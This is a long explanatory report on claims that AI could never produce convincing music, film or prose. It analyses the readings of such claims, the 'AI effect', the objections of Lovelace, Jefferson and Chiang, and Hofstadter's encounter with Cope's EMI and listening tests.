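# Claims that AI could never make convincing songs, films or prose, and what happened to them

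## What a claimed limit is and what it means to change the standard

A claimed limit is a statement that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot, or will never, do something, rather than that it does not do it yet. "AI will never write a convincing song" is an example. People have made such claims about music, film and prose for decades, and machines have since done some of the things the claims ruled out. It is often hard to tell whether a particular claim has failed, because the claim may be vague or people may have given the machine a great deal of help. Sometimes the judges also replace the test of success after the machine has met it, which is called changing the standard or, more commonly, moving the goalposts.

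### Four readings of one sentence

The sentence about the song can mean at least four things:

- No AI system will produce a convincing song at all, even with people helping it.
- No system will produce one without human help.
- No system will produce one that listeners value once they know its origin.
- Whatever a system produces will not count as art.

Only the claims about producing a song, with or without help, are about capability. The claim about what listeners value is a prediction about people. It could remain true forever even if machines wrote flawless songs, or become false because tastes changed, without any change in the machines. The claim about art depends on what "art" means, so two people can agree on every fact about how a song was made and how it sounds and still disagree about whether it is art.

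Suppose a producer has a program generate forty songs, keeps the best one, rewrites its second verse and plays it to listeners, who cannot pick it out from songs that people wrote. The producer then tells them how it was made, and they rate it lower than before. The claim that no system would produce such a song even with help has failed, at least if the machine did enough of the work for the song to count as its own. The case does not affect the claims about unaided machines or about art. The lower rating gives some support to the claim about value but does not prove it, since the song may have lost only part of its appeal. If four people had each meant a different one of these claims when they said that AI would never write a convincing song, perhaps only one of them would have to admit a mistake.

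Much of the disagreement over such claims comes from switching between different readings of them. For example, someone says a machine will never produce a good song, and when one does, the reply is that a person picked the song out of forty. That may be true, and it may matter, but it supports the claim that a machine can't produce a good song unaided, which nobody had made until then.

### What "convincing" leaves open

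In Alan Turing's test, a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis, objects that Turing didn't specify the number of observers, their qualifications, the length of time or the number of occasions. The objection is to his inference from successful imitation to thought, but the phrase "a convincing song" leaves the same details unspecified. A song might convince a hundred people who half hear it in a café but not ten composers who have an afternoon to study the score.

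The usual way to check whether AI work is convincing is a blind test, in which judges compare works without being told which ones people made and which ones machines made. Testers can ask the judges which song the machine made or which song is better. These are different questions, because a listener can spot the machine's song every time and still prefer it.

A blind test hides a work's provenance, meaning who or what made it, and how. It can therefore provide evidence about the claims about capability, but it cannot show whether listeners value a song whose origin they know. To find that out, researchers have to present the same work to people under different descriptions. The label effect is the difference between the ratings the work gets when it is described as a machine's and when it is described as a person's.

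Provenance includes what people contributed to a work made with AI, whether by prompting (telling the system in words what to produce), writing parts, choosing among outputs or editing. A claim about machines working "without human help" needs to specify which of these count as help. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) notes in a footnote that current tools typically still need a person to write the first prompt, but that this step can now largely be automated too. If the prompt alone counts as help, the claim depends on a step that is fairly easy to remove. Choosing and editing are more substantial contributions, and an audience usually cannot tell how much of either was done.

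A proxy is a measurable achievement that people use as a sign of something harder to measure, as they use a chart place as a sign of musical quality. Chess is the best-known proxy that proved unreliable. Bailey explains in *Reframing the "AI Effect"* that people once thought only a superintelligent machine could beat a human at chess, because they assumed that playing really well meant playing as humans do, which draws on many abilities at once. Then IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, though it could do nothing except play chess. A chart place could be unreliable too, since a song can climb because listeners are curious about the machine behind it.

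### Never, not with this method, not soon

Taken strictly, saying that AI could "never" do something means that there is a limit in principle. Something about computers rules it out, no matter how fast they become or what methods people find. If the claim is about output, one well-documented counterexample refutes it. Repeated failures can't confirm it, because the next system might succeed, so support for it has to come from an argument about what computers are.

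Such arguments are often about something other than output. A critic in The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* builds on Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a computing engine can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". The critic grants that computers keep performing feats that look like thinking, explains why they do, and still insists that they are not thinking. This is a consistent limit in principle, but it applies to thinking, and accepting it gives no reason to doubt that a computer will produce a convincing song.

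A task's difficulty for people is weak evidence that AI will never do it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) cites the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it is difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. It is therefore a poor argument that machines will never write songs because songwriting takes rare talent, or that they soon will because almost anybody can hum a tune.

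"Not with this method" is a narrower claim, and it can be correct even if machines succeed by another method. The evidence for it is how the method's results change with more data and computing power, and what the method lacks by design. Communications of the ACM describes one change of method in neural networks (programs that learn from examples), which were traditionally used to recognise patterns. A 2014 paper set two networks against each other, one to imitate the training data and the other to tell real from fake, and used the second network's output to train the first. Within a few years neural networks were generating startlingly realistic portraits, videos and musical works. Text systems such as ChatGPT use yet another method, the transformer. A sceptic in 2010 who doubted that the pattern-recognisers of the day would ever compose may have been right about them, but if the sceptic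 wrote "AI", the claim also covered every later method.

A claimed limit is much easier to check if it names a method, or at least a kind of system, than if it is about "AI". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people typically use the term as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies that exist or soon will, and that it does not. Sellers also stretch the term. Communications of the ACM's *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence* mentions claims of AI in washing machines.

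"Not soon" is a claim about dates. Recent rates of progress are evidence for or against it, but what happens by the deadline settles it. Later success doesn't refute it. If someone said in 1990 that no machine would write a convincing song before 2000, only a song written before 2000 could prove them wrong. Without a date, "not soon" is hard to hold anyone to. People retelling a claim can easily drop its date or its method, and what remains then reads as "never".

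### The AI effect and where the phrase comes from

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligent, creative or distinctively human once a machine has it. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) describes how people assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, then reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. Turing anticipated something close to this in a 1948 report, where he wrote that we have "little temptation to imagine intelligence" in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

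Writers usually trace the idea to Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, and Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, but both quotations have changed as people repeated them. McCorduck's best-known sentence, from 1979, describes how every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a "chorus of critics" answered that this was not thinking. The common version, quoted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*, leaves out the opening, which mentions creativity. Willison (2024), a programmer, posted a fuller version on his weblog that begins "There is superstition about creativity, and for that matter, about thinking in every sense".

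Her phrase "odd paradox" belongs to a different passage, which Wikipedia cites to page 423 of the 2004 edition of her book *Machines Who Think*, so dating the phrase to 1979 would require checking the first edition. The paradox is that practical successes of AI soon disappeared into the fields that found them useful, where they became "silent partners" and left AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. It concerns who gets the credit. A bank can call its fraud-detection program software without ever considering whether the program thinks. AI100's *Defining AI*, part of a long-running Stanford study of the field, treats "AI effect" and "odd paradox" as two names for one pattern, as do many others. The chorus of critics is the closer parallel for songs and novels, because the dispute over them is about whether the machine's work counts.

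Tesler's saying usually appears as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", the form in which Douglas Hofstadter printed it in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* in 1979. Tesler corrects it in *CV*, a page on his own website, where he says that his words, around 1970, were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The popular version is a joke about the boundaries of a research field, while Tesler's is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who must therefore say that whatever a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence. With "creativity" in place of "intelligence", his version also covers the disputes over art, which the popular version fits much less well. The correction rests on Tesler's memory. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list about his research into the saying, lists the "intelligence"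 wording only from 2017, when Kasparov attributed it to Tesler.

The idea was in print years before 1979. O'Toole's earliest example is from 1971, when Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with the remark that AI is "a collective name for problems" that nobody can yet solve properly with a computer. It is not certain who named the effect. Wikipedia reports that the scholar Edward Geist credits John McCarthy, who coined "artificial intelligence", but Geist was writing in 2016. The complaint that nobody calls a thing AI once it works is also attributed to McCarthy, but O'Toole finds no such attribution before October 2011, after McCarthy's death.

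These remarks all come from people in or close to the field, some of whom had reason to feel they had received too little credit. The remarks show that the complaint is old and widespread, but it takes experiments to show whether ordinary judges behave this way, and researchers have since run them.

### What counts as changing the standard

A standard has changed only if a person or institution held it, a machine met it, and the same person or institution then replaced it with another. The chorus of critics that McCorduck describes is not enough to show this, because the critics who said that playing checkers was not thinking may never have accepted checkers as a test of thinking.

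Sometimes two standards have existed side by side all along. Reviewing a book by McCorduck and Edward Feigenbaum, The New York Review of Books said that whether a large Japanese computing project was really ambitious depended on the standard. By the standard that the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell evidently held twenty-five years earlier, not much remained to do. But if "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings, the prospects of full success were very dim. A critic who had used the usual meanings throughout did not change the standard.

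Chess and the Turing test are clearer cases. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, people considered chess a good measure of intelligence, but largely abandoned it as one after programs outplayed the masters by mechanically searching through possible moves. The Turing test similarly lost its standing as a "gold standard" once language models had effectively passed it. The essay also discusses a further test and raises the question of whether the standard would have to change again if machines passed it.

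People can have respectable motives for changing the standard. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives two interpretations of such changes. People may be redefining intelligence, apparently on purpose, to exclude the newest machine, or they may be revising their tests because they understand intelligence better. According to Wikipedia, McCarthy criticised the AI effect but also dismissed Deep Blue as brute force with no deep understanding of chess. He wanted machines to succeed, but he thought this success showed less than people had hoped.

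An ability doesn't become worthless when people stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) describes how calculators led people to stop regarding arithmetic as part of intelligence and, increasingly, to leave it out of intelligence tests. People still value correct sums. Songwriting could likewise stop being a sign of creative talent while listeners enjoy the songs as much as before.

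### Four verdicts, and the opposite error

This report gives each claimed limit one of four verdicts. A limit is overtaken if a documented work or result does what the claim, as originally worded, said AI could not do. It is standing if such a result could exist but none is known. That verdict is always provisional for an open-ended "never", but permanent for a claim whose deadline passed without a counterexample. A limit is undecided if the evidence conflicts or is missing, which often happens with claims about unaided machines because nobody recorded what the people involved did. It is untestable as worded if no result could count against it.

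A claim that is "untestable as worded" can still be reasonable, or even true. The American Scholar critic's view that computers do not think may be correct, but no song can be evidence for or against it. Often a small change, such as naming the judges and a date, would make a claim testable, but the changed version is a new claim and its verdict does not apply to the original.

The verdict on a sentence depends on how it is read. If the context shows which of the four readings the author meant, that is the one to judge. If it doesn't, it is fairer to give a verdict for each plausible reading than to choose the one that makes the author look most foolish.

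The same rules apply to the opposite error, announcing machine success too early. After his General Problem Solver program of 1957, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1967. Deep Blue did not beat Kasparov until thirty years after that date, so the prediction failed even though a machine did eventually win. Likewise, a song from 2024 does not refute a sceptic who said "not before 2000". When predictions have no date, only the sceptic's can be refuted, because a single success disproves "never", while "one day" could always still come.

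People can also announce success too early, by crediting the machine with more than it did in making an existing work. The tendency to imagine intelligence in a computer's behaviour is called the ELIZA effect, after a 1960s chatbot, and *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* calls the AI effect its conceptual dual. Turing noticed this tendency too, writing in the 1948 report that playing chess against a machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits "against something alive". An announcement that AI has written a hit song therefore raises the same questions as the claim that it never will, beginning with what the people did and who the judges were.

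## The reasons given for saying machines could never do it

In the paper that proposed his test, Turing (1950) complained that people who say a machine will never do some particular thing usually give no reasons. When the subject is art, the reasons people do give are mostly versions of four arguments: machines only carry out orders, they feel nothing, they can only rework what they learned from, and a person who types a short request leaves nearly all the choices to the machine.

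### Machines originate nothing

Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine was a nineteenth-century design for a general-purpose mechanical computer. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of a paper about it by L. F. Menabrea, an engineer officer from Turin, and added long notes of her own. In the last of her notes to the *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. As an argument about art, the remark comes out like this:

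1. A computer does only what people know how to order it to do.
2. Anything new in the result therefore comes from the people who gave the orders.
3. Making art means originating something.
4. So a computer cannot make art.

Lovelace herself seems to have thought that a machine could compose music without "originating" anything, whatever she meant by that word. In an earlier note she wrote that if the relations between musical pitches could be expressed in a form the engine could work on, it "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music of any degree of complexity". In another she mentioned that people could make up arbitrary mathematical laws and use the engine to get results from them that they would not otherwise have thought of, though she expected little from this beyond amusement. Her remark about originating comes in a passage against exaggerated ideas of the engine's powers,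 where she also warns that people tend to overrate a new thing at first and then undervalue it.

Retellings have broadened Lovelace's remark. In an extract on Literary Hub from their 2024 book *Feeding the Machine*, Mark Graham, Callum Cant and James Muldoon write that she believed the machine incapable of independent learning, but the lines they quote from her do not mention learning. According to Gonçalves's *Can machines think?*, a history of the debates behind Turing's paper, the physicist Douglas Hartree quoted Lovelace in 1949 to support his protest against newspapers that called computers "electronic brains". He was more careful, adding that her remark did not rule out equipment that could learn, though the machines of the time did not seem to have this ability.

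Turing had already answered the argument in a lecture in February 1947. He agreed that a computer only carries out instructions, because if it did anything else, it would have made a mistake. But he asked whether people had to plan every job in detail before giving it to a computer, as they had until then. He said a machine that could alter its own instructions could learn from experience.

The argument fails because programmers can write a computer's instructions without knowing how to order the particular result. For example, the developers of AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, gave it the rules and let it play millions of games against itself. Graham, Cant and Muldoon describe how it found moves that no human had ever played and that made no sense by the standards of human play.

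In 1950 Turing answered two further versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new, and he replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not simply grow out of what they had been taught. The second was that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines often surprised him, largely because he did his calculations hastily and carelessly. That is a weak defence of machine creativity, because surprise caused by a person's own carelessness doesn't show that the machine created anything. His better argument was that people wrongly assume that knowing a fact means knowing everything that follows from it, when working out the consequences can produce something nobody knew.

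In the early 2000s, the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and his team tried to turn Lovelace's objection into a test, which they named after her. Under this test, a program counts as creative if its programmers cannot explain how it produced its output. Graham, Cant and Muldoon point out that an inexplicable output may also be worthless, and that developers with enough time should be able to explain almost anything their program does. They would ask instead whether the output contains something new that people judge valuable. By that standard, they found a strong case that chess engines are creative and, in 2024, a much weaker case for writing tools.

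The part of Lovelace's remark that still holds is about credit. In a 1951 BBC talk, which appears in the Turing Digital Archive's *Turing Quotes*, Turing agreed that where a mathematician has planned the whole procedure in advance, "it is fair to say that the machine doesn't originate anything". Similarly, a composer who writes a program to arrange her own phrases by her own rules has made the piece herself, however good it is. The less people work out beforehand, the weaker their claim to credit becomes, but that does not settle whether the machine deserves the credit they lose.

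### Art needs felt experience

On 9 June 1949 Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, gave a lecture in London called *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. In Turing's quotation from it, Jefferson refused to accept that "machine equals brain" until a machine produced a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by "the chance fall of symbols". The machine would also have to know that it had written the work. The Times reported the lecture the next day in slightly different words, but with the same condition. Jefferson's argument was therefore this:

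1. To equal a brain, a machine would have to write its sonnet because of what it felt, and know that it had written it.
2. No mechanism can feel anything.
3. So no machine equals a brain.

Jefferson's argument does not rule out a machine that writes a good sonnet. He even called it "an easy contrivance" to make a machine signal feelings that it does not have. Much of his objection was to the word "think". The introduction to *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) quotes his remark from the same lecture that when we hear it said that wireless valves think, "we may despair of language". His argument limits the poetry a machine could write only if one also assumes that felt emotion leaves something in a poem that readers notice and that nothing else could have put there.

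When a reporter from The Times asked Turing for a response, he said he did not think "you can even draw the line about sonnets". He added that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. The British Medical Journal, which printed the lecture two weeks later, guessed in an editorial that he did not mean this too seriously.

Turing's considered reply to Jefferson, in his 1950 paper, was an imaginary oral examination. An examiner questions a machine about its sonnet, whose first line is Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, it says, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's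 day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these an easy contrivance. If Jefferson insisted that only being the machine could show whether it thinks, he would have to say the same about other people, and Turing expected most people to give up the argument rather than accept that.

People can doubt that a machine feels without doubting that other people do, because we have more to go on with other people than their conversation. They have bodies like ours and get hurt by the same things. *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that if a machine repeated "I feel toothache", we would not attach the same significance to it as when a human being says it. We might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. Turing's examination would rule out a recording, which cannot answer questions that nobody foresaw, but it does not show whether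 whatever gives the answers feels anything. Even a very good sonnet by a machine would not settle whether Jefferson's premise that no mechanism can feel is true.

### "You will never be able to make one to do X"

Turing replied separately to what he called arguments from various disabilities, in which someone grants that machines can do many things but insists that they will never do some other thing. His examples included being kind, enjoying strawberries and cream, making someone fall in love with them and doing something really new. He thought people mostly reach these claims by generalising. A man has seen thousands of machines, all ugly and each good for one narrow purpose, and he concludes that machines have to be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. He blamed many of the limits people had noticed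 on small storage, and said that until shortly before he wrote, a capacity of even a thousand digits was very rare.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who concludes from a hundred bad machine poems that machines cannot write poetry, because the sample excludes programs that have not been written yet. However, Turing's explanation shows only that the sceptic has too little evidence. It gives no reason to expect that machines will write good poems, and some items on his list are still open to doubt for other reasons.

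Turing also suspected that many of these claims were disguised versions of the argument about feeling. He wrote that describing a method a machine could use will not make much of an impression, because people think the method, which has to be mechanical, is "really rather base". Someone who reacts this way is objecting to the method, even if their claim sounded like a prediction about what the machine would produce.

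### Learning from past work gives only more of the same

Lovelace's objection seemed to apply to machines that follow detailed orders. The composer and computer-music researcher Palle Dahlstedt has an argument about machines that learn. Science News' *Artificial intelligence challenges what it means to be creative* gives his view of programs like the one behind *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that sold at auction in 2018 for $432,500. Such programs, he says, converge toward the mean and make something typical of what is already out there, whereas creativity is supposed to move away from the typical. Spelled out, the argument is:

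1. A program that learns from finished works learns what is typical of them.
2. What it makes will therefore be typical too.
3. Creative work departs from the typical.
4. So such a program is not creative.

Dahlstedt suggests that to become creative, AI "would have to model the causes of the music" and the conditions in which it came about, rather than the results. His claim is about method, and he does not say that AI could never be creative. The actor and director Ben Affleck has made a similar argument about film.

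The weak step in this argument is the assumption that a program that learns what is typical can produce only what is typical. A language model, for example, estimates how likely each possible next word is and then usually draws one at random according to those odds, so an unlikely word sometimes comes up and changes the odds for everything after it. The result need not match the average of what the model learned from, just as no throw of a die gives the average throw, 3.5. The draws do favour what is common, so Dahlstedt is right that the results lean toward the typical, and they can be very bland without some push from the user. But the user can ask for something stranger, or generate many versions and keep the odd ones.

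People also complain that such programs only recombine what they have learned, but this is a much less serious restriction than averaging. The seven notes of a major scale can form about 13.8 billion (7^12) different twelve-note melodies, even without varying the rhythm. Every one of them recombines familiar notes, as most human melodies do. The vast majority are no good, and the hard part is finding the few that are. AlphaZero could find its new chess moves because the rules of chess determine who won. No rule determines which of two melodies is better, so a program has to rely on examples of what people liked or on a person who chooses.

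The premise that creative work departs from the typical is also less relevant to convincing work than it seems. Many songs that people love sound a lot like other songs, so being typical would hardly make a machine's song less convincing and may even make it more so.

The remaining claim is about originality in a stronger sense, such as starting a new style. Science News reports a related worry that these programs could not take in new influences from their environment. In October 1949, the mathematician Max Newman discussed minds and machines with Turing, Jefferson and others at Manchester. In notes from the discussion, which Jack Copeland edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Newman says that logic cannot settle the dispute. He says it must rest on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new, and that this belief is "to be worked on experimentally". He thought the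 interesting question was whether a machine could produce Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of formal proof.

A musical equivalent would be to train a program only on music from before 1900 and see whether it ever produces something like jazz. Skill at imitation would not be enough to pass. The test would be harsh, though, because jazz took many musicians many years to develop, and a single person who had heard only the earlier music would almost certainly fail too.

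### Too few choices

In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, an essay for The New Yorker, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) cautiously generalises that art results from making a lot of choices. He estimates that a ten-thousand-word story takes roughly ten thousand choices and a hundred-word prompt about a hundred, so someone who prompts for the story has made perhaps one per cent of them. The program has to fill in the rest. It can average what other writers have done, which gives the least interesting choices possible, or it can mimic one writer, which gives a derivative story. Chiang concludes that neither way creates interesting art.

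Chiang's count of choices supports his conclusion about credit fairly well, since a person who typed a hundred words did not write the story. But it gives no reason to think the story is bad. If a program made the other ninety-nine per cent of the choices well, the story would be good, though the prompter would deserve little credit for it. To conclude that the story is bad, Chiang also needs the premise that a program can only average or mimic, which is the recombination argument again, with the same weak step.

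Chiang allows exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than a hundred thousand images with DALL-E 2, an image generator, repeatedly revising his prompts and the pictures to arrive at the twenty he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. Chiang thinks someone who controls a program in such detail can deserve to be called an artist. But he doubts that companies want to sell tools that take months of work, because the selling point is that the program produces vastly more than the user puts in. That is a forecast about products, and a company could prove it wrong without any advance in what AI can do.

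Miller's case also shows how hard it is to count choices. He looked at about five thousand images for each one he showed, so he made more choices than the author of a short story if every image he judged counts as one. But choices can also be measured by information. Picking one image out of five thousand takes as much information as freely choosing one word from a vocabulary of five thousand, which is equivalent to twelve or thirteen yes-or-no answers. By that measure, selecting all twenty pictures comes to no more than twenty words, leaving aside his prompts and revisions. Chiang does not say which measure he means, and without one his argument can't be applied to a producer who picks one song out of forty.

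The essay drew replies within days, and some changed its claim. Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, quotes Chiang as saying that AI "isn’t going to make great art", though the word "great" is not in Chiang's title. Oliver agrees that AI writes poor poetry but disagrees that the nature of the technology explains it. He finds it somewhat puzzling that programs that are good at so much else have made so little progress in poetry. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, says that AI art is real but not revolutionary. Wong takes Chiang to mean that nobody can use AI to make art, which is a stronger claim than what Chiang wrote about Miller.

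Chiang's claims about output are guarded. He calls the fiction that programs wrote in 2024 terrible but says one can imagine it improving, and he thinks it "not impossible" that programs will one day do anything a human can, though not in the next few years. He saves the word "never" for the last lines of the essay, after he has moved on from the number of choices. There he says that people bring meaning into the world by living in interaction with others, and that an auto-complete algorithm can never do that. The blog post *AI can't make art, only you can* argues that this was his real point, and that what matters is the person who gives the choices meaning, however many there are.

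### From how a work is made to what an audience notices

The argument from feeling is that people make art out of felt experience, and the argument from recombination is that they make it by departing from what came before. Proponents of both infer that, because machines don't work this way, listeners or readers will notice a difference in what they make. Douglas Hofstadter reasoned this way about music in 1979.

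The inference holds only if no other process could produce the features an audience responds to. People rarely state this premise, and one good counterexample would refute it. Science News mentions a study in which participants struggled to tell musical phrases by Johann Sebastian Bach from those of Kulitta, a program that had learned from his compositions. Kulitta learned only from past work, and there is no reason to think it felt anything. This counterexample covers only phrases, so someone could still argue that listeners would hear the difference over a whole Mass, but that would be a new claim to test.

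Chiang gives an even simpler example, although he uses it for another purpose. Some butterflies have large dark spots on their wings that birds mistake for a predator's eyes, even though no predator is there. Chiang's point is that the butterfly is still not a predator, and he is right about that too. Similarly, Kulitta's phrases do not show that the program felt or meant anything. If the phrases had been unconvincing, that would not have shown that the program felt nothing, since people with deep feelings also write bad poems.

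We can sometimes predict what an audience will notice from how a work is made. If a program keeps track of only the last few pages it has written, a dead character may reappear later in a long novel. This is a better argument than "it has no feelings" because it gives a mechanism and a fault that readers can look for, but it stops applying once somebody builds a program that can keep track of the whole book.

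The claim about meaning does not depend on anything an audience can detect. Chiang discusses an advertisement in which a father uses Google's Gemini to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. He says a letter the girl wrote herself would probably have been indistinguishable from countless others, and would have mattered because it was heartfelt. He says an apology doesn't need to be original either, since "I'm sorry" can be sincere and valuable even though people have said it before. Someone who accepts this can value the girl's own letter above a machine's no matter how well machines write. But because the two letters might read exactly alike, they can't use her sincerity to predict that the athlete could tell which was hers.

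## Music: from imitation Chopin to songs on the charts

In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter claimed in print that there was a limit to the music machines could make, and he later wrote at length about the program that shook his confidence in that claim. His case is about written music, which somebody still has to play. Services such as Suno, which appeared in 2023, turn a short description into a finished recording with singing. The evidence about these services comes from listening tests and charts.

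### The twenty-dollar music box

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter asked whether a computer program would ever write beautiful music. He answered that composing programs would turn up "no new kinds of beauty" for a long time, as he quotes himself in *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay from about a quarter of a century later. He had also heard people suggest that a mass-produced, twenty-dollar mail-order "music box" might soon produce pieces that Chopin or Bach could have written if they had lived longer. He called this suggestion "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

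The passage he quotes is scornful, but it does not say "never". Part of it is a forecast about originality over a vague period, and the rest is about how soon a cheap product would match Chopin or Bach. An expensive program that imitated Chopin passably in 1995 would contradict neither part, but it would weaken his reason for believing them. He had assumed that what he heard in Chopin "could only have come from a deep human source", which is a version of the argument from feeling. His former student Melanie Mitchell reports in her 2019 book on AI that he told her he would have staked his life on this assumption.

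### A mazurka by EMI

In the spring of 1995 Hofstadter found *Computers and Musical Style*, a book by David Cope, a professor of music at the University of California at Santa Cruz. It included a mazurka in the style of Chopin by Cope's program, Experiments in Musical Intelligence (EMI). Hofstadter had played Chopin's own mazurkas dozens of times and felt certain that nobody could fool him about them. He played the piece several times at his piano. He noticed a few small glitches, but the mazurka was new, slightly nostalgic and recognisably like Chopin, and to his surprise it seemed to express something.

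Hofstadter's accounts differ a little on how convincing the piece was. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he adds that he might not have accepted it as a newly discovered Chopin mazurka, but would easily have believed that a graduate student who loved Chopin wrote it. The piece had therefore passed as a person's work, a lower standard than the one in his 1979 passage, where the music box had to produce what Chopin might have written.

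EMI worked by what Cope called recombinant music. The program took a set of pieces by one composer, cut them up and put the fragments together in a new order. Two rules kept the result coherent, in Hofstadter's summary:

1. Locally, each voice should flow from one fragment to the next much as voices do in the source pieces.
2. Globally, each fragment should stand in a position similar to the one it had in its source.

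He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where a piece has to fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. If the program has just placed a fragment in which the melody rises while the bass stays still, the local rule limits it to fragments that continue those two lines as Chopin might have. If one of these comes from the closing bars of a mazurka, the global rule keeps it out of the middle of the new piece. The program needs both rules, because the local rule alone could produce smooth music that wandered, while the global rule alone would put fragments in the right places but join them badly.

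EMI had many other mechanisms for picking up a composer's habits, which Hofstadter doesn't describe, and they took Cope a long time to develop. He had started in 1981, and his early results were amateurish. Hofstadter thought Cope had put far more work into EMI than most AI researchers ever put into one project. EMI therefore depended heavily on people, since Chopin supplied the material and Cope spent years working out how to take it apart and reassemble it.

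Hofstadter also admits that if he had only read how EMI worked, he would have paid it little or no attention, because the principles did not sound new or even very promising. He had to hear the music to take the program seriously, which is a reason to doubt anyone who judges what a program can produce from a description of its method, as Hofstadter did in 1979.

### Votes in lecture halls

Hofstadter then lectured about EMI around the United States and Canada, and he nearly always had his audience vote on which music was Bach's. They heard a handful of short two-voice pieces, knowing that at least one was by Bach and at least one was EMI's imitation of him. Usually about two thirds picked out the real Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners.

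If a hundred people guessed independently between two pieces, the chance of 67 or more being right would be less than one in a thousand. So if such results kept coming up, the audiences were probably hearing some difference between Bach and EMI. Sceptics can cite the majority who heard a difference, while admirers of EMI can cite the third of the audience who mistook a program's music for Bach's despite being forewarned.

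In a second round, Hofstadter usually played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. He says that when he did this at the Eastman School of Music, in New York State, almost all the teachers of composition and theory took EMI's for the real one. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, wrote to him that the answer brought "a collective gasp". Mitchell, retelling the story, writes that "many" of the faculty were fooled and that the real mazurka was little known.

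None of these votes was a controlled study. Hofstadter does not say how he chose the pieces, how many people voted or whether they could see their neighbours' hands. At Eastman everyone judged the same two mazurkas, so the result could depend on that pair. If the Chopin was slightly unusual, the whole faculty could have made the same reasonable mistake. The vote is good evidence that experts can mistake an imitation of Chopin for the original, but much weaker evidence of how often they would do so with other pieces.

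### Three causes for pessimism

Hofstadter thought it would be cowardly and dishonest to dismiss EMI's music as trivial, so he asked what would follow if such a simple program could write moving music. In his gloomier moods he listed three "causes for pessimism": Chopin is a lot shallower than he had thought, or all music is, or the human mind is. If EMI could produce piece after piece that moved him as Chopin's did, he would have to consider that Chopin had been a very fluent craftsman and not the deeply feeling artist he thought he knew. The third possibility was the worst for him, because it would mean that a handful of chips could do the work of a brain's hundred billion neurons without knowing anything of living or dying. He had long been convinced that people are machines of a kind, but EMI's simplicity upset him.

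This is related to the AI effect, but Hofstadter kept the same standard. He accepted that a machine might be meeting it and feared that he would have to think less of the people who had met it before.

A fourth possibility, which Hofstadter does not list, is that the feeling he heard was Chopin's, preserved in the fragments of his music that EMI recombined. EMI would then show that a program without feelings can rearrange expressive music and keep it expressive, but not that expressive music can come from a process with no feeling anywhere in it. The same argument applies to today's systems, since they also learn from human recordings, but it weakens the more a new song differs from any particular old one.

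In the essay, Hofstadter stops short of recanting and says he has reached no clear resolution. He wonders whether EMI catches only the shallow trademarks of a style, and whether shallow and deep ones really differ. He also treats the twenty-dollar box as something people have only begun to work towards. He sounded more certain in 2014 when, according to Mitchell, he told a group of Google engineers that EMI had terrified him and admitted he had been "dead wrong" about chess. He had expected that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone.

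In a 2023 interview, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, Hofstadter said that his old belief that machines rivaling human intelligence were very far off had collapsed. About a week earlier, The Atlantic had published a much more dismissive article by him. These statements are about AI in general, and no new musical evidence prompted them, so they add little to what he had already conceded about Chopin.

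### Ninety-seven per cent

Systems such as Suno and Udio have to get the voice, the instruments and the sound of the recording right as well as the notes. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people couldn't tell AI-generated music from human-made music. The polling firm Ipsos had surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 online in eight countries from 6 to 10 October. Respondents heard three tracks and had to say whether each was fully AI-generated; two were. According to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025), all three were rock, and the human-made one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

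*97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music*, an article from The Verge, explains that anyone who did not get all three tracks right failed Deezer's test, a definition missing from Deezer's announcement. Someone who tosses a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½), so 87.5% of coin-tossers would fail.

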